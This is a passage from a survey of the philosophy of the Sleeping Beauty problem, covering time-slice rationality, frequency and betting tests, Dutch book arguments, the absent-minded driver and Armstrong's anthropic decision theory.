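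Builes argues that anyone who accepts time-slice rationality should be a double halfer, whose credence in heads is 1/2 throughout. The first argument, about accuracy, lets h be Beauty's credence in heads when she wakes and sets the penalty at each waking to (1 − h)² after heads and h² after tails. The expected total penalty over her wakings is (1 − h)²/2 + 2h²/2, so to minimise it she should choose h = 1/3. If she minimises the expected average instead, tails contributes only h²/2 and she should choose 1/2.

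Builes then changes the story so that after tails a newly made duplicate wakes on Tuesday instead of Beauty. Each woman now has only one waking of her own in either world, so minimising her own total gives 1/2. A woman who aims at the lowest total must therefore give heads 1/3 or 1/2 depending on whether the Tuesday sleeper is really her. If surgeons replaced half her body on Monday night and she were 50% confident that she would survive, her credence in heads would be 5/12. She could then change it by reading philosophy journals. If they lowered her confidence in survival to 1/4, it would become 11/24. (Builes gives 3/8, which reverses the weights.)

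This is a good objection to counting only one's own wakings. But someone who defends 1/3 can count the duplicate's waking too, and give heads 1/3 in both stories without asking who is who. Builes's second argument targets this reply. If all fitting centres count, a theory on which history repeats forever should get credence 1 as long as it had any chance of being true. Those who accept the Elga approach must accept that consequence, but it does not conflict with time-slice rationality.

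Elga and Lewis both accepted that Beauty's credence in heads must rise when she hears that it is Monday, because she rules out a tails centre and no heads centre. Builes's third argument replies that this is a requirement on how credences change, and under time-slice rationality there are no basic requirements of that kind. The requirement is also not easy to derive from her evidence at each time. Nick Bostrom observed that when she wakes, her evidence includes "I have not been told that it is Monday", and that she loses this evidence when she is told. Titelbaum's framework implies that her credence should rise, but it relies on a principle that he classes as a constraint across times.

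Suppose someone watching a clock considers two worlds possible at 9:00 and gives each a credence of 1/2. At 9:01 she has replaced the centre in each world with a new one. Meacham points out that unless some further principle connects the new centres with the old, her credences in the two worlds could change to any values just because a minute has passed. He suggests requiring a centre and its successor to have the same prior.

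Schwarz thinks that earlier credences matter in their own right. In *Dynamic rationality*, he says that if beliefs had to match only what the senses now convey, we would have to give up most of our beliefs about our surroundings whenever we closed our eyes. Defenders of time-slice rationality will answer that present evidence includes memories, but Schwarz complains that they rarely explain what they count as evidence. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) argues that people should even keep beliefs that their earlier evidence supported and their later evidence does not. Otherwise they would foreseeably become less accurate, and they could manipulate their future evidence to become more confident of pleasant conclusions. He admits that he and Meacham do not seem to have convinced anyone that their rule is right, and he blames the widespread view that no such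 rules exist.

He also thinks that this disagreement lies behind much of the dispute about Beauty. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz says that 1/2 is the most plausible answer if genuine norms link beliefs at different times, and that the answer is 1/3 if none do. He accepts that Beauty's evidence on Monday, taken alone, supports heads to degree 1/3. What she knows about the experiment supports heads and tails equally on each of the two days, and being awake rules out heads on Tuesday, leaving three equally probable positions. He thinks she should still give heads 1/2, because she had that credence on Sunday and has to update it in the way that makes her later credences most accurate.

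Builes and Schwarz draw different conclusions from the claim that only present evidence matters. Builes considers which worlds Beauty's evidence leaves open, and gets a credence of 1/2 in heads because it leaves open both the heads world and the tails world. Schwarz considers which positions within those worlds it leaves open, and gets 1/3 because he counts "heads, and it is Tuesday" as a position that Beauty might have been in and now knows she is not. Time-slice rationality, the view that no norms link a person's credences at different times, does not settle which of them is right, because it leaves open whether evidence bears on worlds directly or only through the centres they contain.

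## Checking credences by frequencies and bets

Principles about updating don't settle the dispute over Beauty's credence in heads, so we can try two tests used for other probabilities. We can compare a credence with how often the event happens, or check whether someone who bets according to it is bound to lose money. Both tests work well for the commuter who wonders about rain, but for Beauty the result depends on what we count and how the bets pay.

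### Experiments and wakings

Suppose the researchers run the experiment 1,000 times and the coin lands heads in 500 of them. Those 500 experiments contain 500 wakings, and the 500 with tails contain 1,000. So the coin lands heads in half of the experiments, but only a third of the wakings follow heads. Halpern describes this as the difference between counting "trials" and counting "times", which give the two familiar answers, 1/2 and 1/3.

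The HT credence in a world is its frequency among the experiments in which the agent has her present evidence at least once, while the Elga credence is its frequency among the occasions on which she has it. In Conitzer's story, Beauty sees one of two coins each day. In 1,000 experiments, she should see heads at least once in about 750, and the coins should match in about 250 of those, so the HT credence that they match is 1/3. She should see heads on about 1,000 occasions, and the coins should match on about 500 of them, so the Elga credence is 1/2.

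The two counts agree whenever the agent knows the time, because she can then have her present evidence only once in each experiment. If the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday, for example, the 1,000 experiments contain 1,000 such announcements, and 500 of them follow heads. These frequencies count against Lewis's view that her credence in heads should then be 2/3, but they don't settle whether it should be 1/2 or 1/3 before she hears the news.

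A defender of 1/2 can also object that repeating the experiment changes the question. Suppose one woman goes through it twice and cannot tell which experiment she is in. If both coins land heads, all her wakings are in heads experiments. If only one lands heads, a third of her wakings are, and if neither does, none are. The HT approach with equal shares, which keeps the probabilities of the worlds and divides each evenly among its wakings, therefore gives heads on the present experiment's coin a credence of 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/12. With many repetitions this credence approaches 1/3, which is also the long-run frequency of heads among wakings, so the dispute is about what to believe in a single experiment.

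Requiring Beauty to be well calibrated does not help either. Calibration means that events to which she gives a credence of 1/2 should happen half the time, but Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, points out that this could mean half of her estimates or half of the trials. These differ because she makes one estimate after heads and two after tails.

### Three betting games

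Halpern compares three games in which Beauty guesses how a fair coin landed. In one, she gets $1 for every correct answer. If she always says "tails", she has an even chance of winning $2, so her expected winnings are $1, compared with $0.50 if she always says "heads". She would be indifferent between the two if a correct "heads" paid $2.

In another game, she can win at most $1 per experiment. If the coin lands tails, she gets $1 for saying "tails" at both wakings and $0.50 for saying it at only one. In the last game, someone offers her the bet at only one waking. If the coin lands heads, this has to be Monday's waking, and if it lands tails, an adversary chooses which of the two wakings to use.

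| How the bet works | Always "heads" | Always "tails" | Credence in heads it seems to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays at each waking | $0.50 | $1.00 | 1/3 |
| Pays once per experiment | $0.50 | $0.50 | 1/2 |
| Offered at one waking only | $0.50 | $0.50 | 1/2 |

Halpern says that the bet paid at each waking suits someone who wants as many correct answers as possible, and the bet offered once suits someone who wants the current answer to be correct. But if Beauty knows the rules, receiving the single offer gives her evidence. Each world contains exactly one waking at which she receives it, so the HT and Elga approaches both give heads 1/2 once she hears the offer. The game therefore does not support a credence of 1/2 before the offer.

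We can also find the fair prices without deciding what Beauty should believe about the day. Suppose a ticket costs x dollars and pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If she buys one at every waking, she gains 1 − x after heads and loses 2x after tails, so the price is fair when (1 − x)/2 = 2x/2, which gives x = 1/3. If the seller settles only one ticket per experiment, the fair price is 1/2. Both calculations use only the probabilities of the two coin outcomes. *Sleeping Beauty's Credences* (Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, 2016) likewise computes fair prices for gambles offered during the experiment using an ordinary probability model without centred propositions.

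The odds a person should accept can differ from her credences even when she isn't unsure of the time. Suppose a bookmaker announces that all stakes will double if a coin lands tails. A sensible customer will not bet on heads at even odds, but she still thinks heads has a probability of 1/2. Beauty's repeated bets have the same structure, so a price of 1/3 doesn't show that her credence in heads is 1/3.

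### Two sure losses

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person will accept one at a time, although together they lose money whatever happens. Philosophers often treat vulnerability to a Dutch book as a sign that someone's credences do not fit together. In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock devised one against a Beauty who gives heads 1/2 both on Sunday and when she wakes:

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
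| Sunday: pay $15, get $30 if tails | −$15 | +$15 |
| Each waking: pay $10, get $20 if heads | +$10 | −$10 twice |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet looks fair to Beauty if her credence is 1/2, but she makes the second one twice if the coin lands tails. To ensure that the bookmaker was not exploiting knowledge that Beauty lacked, Hitchcock imagined the bookmaker sleeping and waking on the same schedule as her. The bookmaker could not tell which day it was, so he had to offer the same bet at every waking.

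Halpern replies with a Dutch book against someone who gives tails 1/2 on Sunday and 2/3 on waking:

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday: pay $15, get $30 if heads | +$15 | −$15 |
| Waking: pay $20, get $30 if tails, settled once per experiment | −$20 | +$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

Halpern's bets assume payment once per experiment, so although Beauty accepts the waking bet twice after tails, she pays and collects only once. Hitchcock's bets assume payment at each waking. If the bookmaker settled Halpern's waking bet twice, or Hitchcock's only once, Beauty would have a net gain of $5 after tails.

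Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, objects that the argument against 2/3 depends on deception. If the bookmaker makes the waking offer only on Monday and Beauty knows this, she learns from his arrival that it is Monday. She then gives tails a credence of 1/2 and refuses the bet. This objection is a good reason to reject a version in which the bookmaker hides from Beauty that he makes the offer only on Monday. But in the version in the table, he comes at every waking and tells her he will settle once, so she learns nothing about the day.

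Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, also doubt Hitchcock's argument and offer another against Lewis's credences in heads, which are 1/2 on Sunday and 2/3 once Beauty hears that it is Monday. She could pay $15 on Sunday for $30 if tails, and $20 after the announcement for $30 if heads. She then loses $5 whether the coin lands heads (−15 + 10) or tails (15 − 20). This argument avoids the problem of repeated bets, because she makes each bet once and knows what day it is each time. It is a more serious difficulty for Lewis than Hitchcock's bets, but it does not affect the HT approach, which gives heads 1/2 after the announcement.

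### Which bets would Beauty accept?

Hitchcock assumes that a Beauty with credence 1/2 will accept the waking bet. Briggs argues that whether she accepts depends on her decision theory. Beauty has the same evidence and desires at both wakings, so she can be certain she will choose the same way each time. In evidential decision theory, which uses Jeffrey's formula, she takes her present choice as evidence about the other one. In causal decision theory, she treats the other choice as fixed, since she cannot affect it.

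Suppose she gives heads 1/2 and considers paying $10 for $20 if heads. If she is a causal decision theorist, accepting now adds $10 after heads and takes away $10 after tails, so the bet is fair:

1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 10 = 0

A tiny extra payment would persuade her to accept, and Hitchcock's bets would then cost her money. If she is an evidential decision theorist, she counts the loss at the other waking as well:

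1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5

She refuses, and the sure loss never happens. (Briggs's text gives −10, apparently by leaving out the factor of 1/2.)

Briggs then constructs a set of bets that guarantees a loss for an evidential decision theorist who gives heads 1/3. On Sunday, she accepts a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each waking, the bookmaker offers a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. Because she expects to win the $5 twice if the coin landed tails, she values the waking bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0, and accepts it for a tiny extra payment. She then loses $5 whether the coin lands heads (15 − 20) or tails (−15 + 10). A causal decision theorist with the same credences counts only one $5 win, values the waking bet at −$3.33 and refuses it.

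| Credence in heads on waking | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | loses to Hitchcock's bets | refuses the waking bet |
| 1/3 | refuses Briggs's waking bet | loses to Briggs's bets |

Halpern's bets fit the same pattern. Suppose that accepting his waking bet once is enough to put it in force. An evidential decision theorist who gives tails a credence of 2/3 values the bet at 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 20 = 0, so it seems fair to her. But a causal decision theorist who expects to accept at the other waking gains nothing on tails by accepting now, and could lose $20 on heads. So she cannot settle on accepting at both wakings.

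Briggs also proves that the two safe combinations always lead to the same bets. Let P(w) be the probability of a world, n(w) the number of wakings in it, and x(w) what the bet pays at each waking there. In either combination, Beauty accepts a bet if and only if the sum of P(w) × n(w) × x(w) over all worlds is above 0. For the causal bettor, the factor n(w) comes from her credence in a world, which is proportional to P(w) × n(w). The evidential bettor's credence is proportional to P(w) alone, but she multiplies the payoff by n(w) because she expects to receive it at every waking. The proof assumes that her choice provides no evidence about the coin and has no effects besides the stated payoffs.

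If two people accept and refuse exactly the same bets, we can't discover which of them gives heads 1/2 by offering them more bets of this kind. Briggs finds that scoring credences for accuracy leads to the same division, in which causal decision theorists should favour 1/3 and evidential decision theorists 1/2. But Briggs has a separate reason to favour 1/3: adding irrelevant details to the possibilities can change the credences recommended by the HT approach but not those recommended by the Elga approach. For example, under the HT approach, Technicolor Beauty's credence in heads changes when she sees a piece of paper of either colour.

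The evidential combination may not avoid a sure loss in other versions of the experiment. *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer 2015) describes a variant in which evidential decision theorists face a sure loss whether they answer 1/2 or 1/3. The argument requires a choice to be evidence about choices made with different but symmetrical information, as well as about choices made with the same information. An evidential decision theorist could deny this wider connection, but she would need to explain why her choice is evidence only about choices made with exactly the same information.

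Some philosophers doubt that a sure loss would show Beauty's credences to be wrong. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that it would not show her to be irrational, at least if her credence in heads is 1/2. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a small prize in an open one. Causal decision theorists take both boxes and usually end up poorer, but they think the predictor rewards irrational choices. If Beauty loses money on Hitchcock's bets, she could similarly say that each bet was reasonable given what she could affect at the time.

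Armstrong adds that Dutch book arguments rely on an assumption about how Beauty values her other wakings. Hitchcock sums the losses from Monday and Tuesday, which makes sense if one person cares about both losses. If the person who wakes on Tuesday is a duplicate, and the person who wakes on Monday doesn't care about the duplicate's money, nobody suffers the total loss.

Rees argues in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* that people who may occupy several of their possible positions can avoid Dutch books by acting on their betting odds instead of their credences. Rees takes this to suggest that betting odds guide rational action. Milano argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that one can represent the Sleeping Beauty puzzle in standard Bayesian terms, and that the answer of 1/3 then satisfies the usual principles of rationality.

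### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein, the game theorists who introduced Beauty's predicament, also described a choice that raises the same difficulty without a coin. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), a driver's route has two junctions that look alike, and at either one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. He gets 0 if he exits at the first, 4 if he exits at the second, which leads home, and 1 if he drives past both.

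Before setting out, he can plan to continue with some probability p at any junction he reaches. He exits at the second with probability p(1 − p) and passes both with probability p², so the plan is worth:

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* finds the best plan by setting the derivative of the expected payoff, 4 − 6p, to 0, where p is the probability of continuing at each intersection. The driver should continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. Always continuing would give 1, and always exiting would give 0.

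| Run | Probability under the best plan | Junctions reached | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exits at the first | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Exits at the second | 2/9 | 2 | 4 |
| Passes both | 4/9 | 2 | 1 |

The driver can make this plan without a credence about which junction he is at, but a problem arises when he reaches a junction and forms one. Futility Closet's *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (2016) gives a simple version, in which he planned never to exit. At a junction, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, twice as much as going straight on. But if he always reasons this way, he will exit at the first junction and get nothing.

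The best plan can also seem wrong at the junction. On the Elga approach, the first junction has a weight of 1, because every run passes through it, and the second has a weight of 2/3. His credence that he is at the first is therefore 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Suppose he keeps that credence fixed and considers a new probability q of continuing, which he will use from now on. If he is at the first junction, this is worth 4q − 3q². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q. The average is:

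3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q)

This is highest at q = 1/3. He therefore wants to abandon his plan to continue with probability 2/3, although he has learned nothing unexpected and a plan with q = 1/3 was worth only 1 when he set out.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. As Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) note in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, Aumann and his colleagues treat the driver's behaviour at the other junction as fixed. If he is at the first junction and continues, he can then expect 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 from the second. The values of his two options are:

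Continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Since they are equal, he has no reason to depart from the plan. The HT approach with equal shares would give the first junction a credence of 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. With the other choice fixed, continuing would then be worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he would want to continue with probability 1.

A driver who uses the HT approach can still recover the plan if he treats his choice as evidence about what he does at both junctions. Every run passes through his information set, so each keeps the probability his policy gives it, and the policy is worth 4p − 3p² as before. Briggs's two safe combinations therefore both work for the driver. He goes wrong if he combines the Elga approach, which gives extra weight to runs with two junctions, with a policy that governs both junctions, because he then counts the second junction twice.

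*The Forgetful Passenger* also holds that the driver's best plan remains best on the road, but it describes a different effect of forgetting. A passenger can buy a $30 ticket at each of two junctions he cannot tell apart, and each ticket pays $100 if the journey ends at C. With probability 1/2, the journey reaches only the first junction. Otherwise it reaches both and is equally likely to end at B or C. A ticket bought at the first junction has a 1/4 chance of winning, so it is worth $25, and he should refuse it if he knows he is there. If he can't tell where he is, buying a ticket at every junction he reaches has an expected value of 1/2 × (−30) + 1/4 × (−60) + 1/4 × (200 − 60) = $5. The expected gain at the second junction is larger than the expected loss at the first, and he can work this out from the probabilities of the possible journeys.

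*A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* recommends avoiding such problems by describing choices so that no information set contains two decision points on the same path. The HT and Elga approaches would then agree. This may be sound advice for someone designing a model, but it doesn't settle what the driver should believe if he has already forgotten how far he has come.

### Choosing without a credence about the day

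Armstrong proposes to find the right decision directly, using only probabilities that someone outside the experiment would accept. His main principle is that a person can commit her later selves to a choice if they will remember the commitment and share her preferences. For cases where she has no earlier self, such as when the experimenters create her during the experiment, he adds that how a decision problem arose should not affect the choice.

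His example is a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, which Beauty can buy for £x at each waking. Suppose that she cares about the total winnings of all her wakings. Before falling asleep, she values a policy of buying at:

1/2 × 2(1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

She should therefore commit to buying at any price below 2/3. If she cares about the average winnings per waking instead, the policy is worth 1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1/2 − x, and her limit is 1/2. She acts as if tails had probability 2/3 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, but she uses the same probabilities for the coin in both.

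Selfish people are harder to classify. Suppose that heads creates one of two identical women, Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, with equal probability, and tails creates both. Each woman created can buy a ticket that costs x and pays 1 on tails. If Sleeping Beauty cares only about her own body, she loses nothing when Snow White buys a ticket after heads. Her expected gain is then 1/4 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x), so she should pay at most 2/3. If she cares about whichever woman exists after heads, because they are psychologically identical, she counts Snow White's loss too and should pay at most 1/2. To treat selfish agents this way, Armstrong also has to assume that problems with the same possible joint decisions and the same payoffs for each agent should have the same solution. He admits that a causal decision theorist could object that this principle assumes evidential reasoning.

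Armstrong's approach makes bets about the universe somewhat less strange. Nick Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher is almost certain that the universe has a vast number of observers, because the Elga approach favours theories with more people like him. On Armstrong's account, a philosopher who cares only about himself should bet at even odds between the smaller universe and the larger one. A philosopher who cares about total winnings may accept enormous odds on the larger universe, but only because a vast number of copies will win the same bet there. Armstrong's method also works with infinitely many observers if the utilities are bounded or there are finitely many options, whereas the Elga approach fails because an infinite total cannot be rescaled to 1.

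Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these cases and says he is looking for correct decisions, not correct probabilities. But a person can wonder how the coin landed when she has no bet to make, and the average-minded Beauty's limit of 1/2 reflects what she values, so she cannot use it to decide how confident to be. Even some choices seem to need the missing credence. When Lingens and the other amnesiac choose alike, one of them gets out whichever way they go, so an outsider who cares about them equally has no reason to prefer either policy. But if Lingens has grounds for being 70% confident that he is at Stanford, and wants only to get out himself, he needs those grounds to choose.
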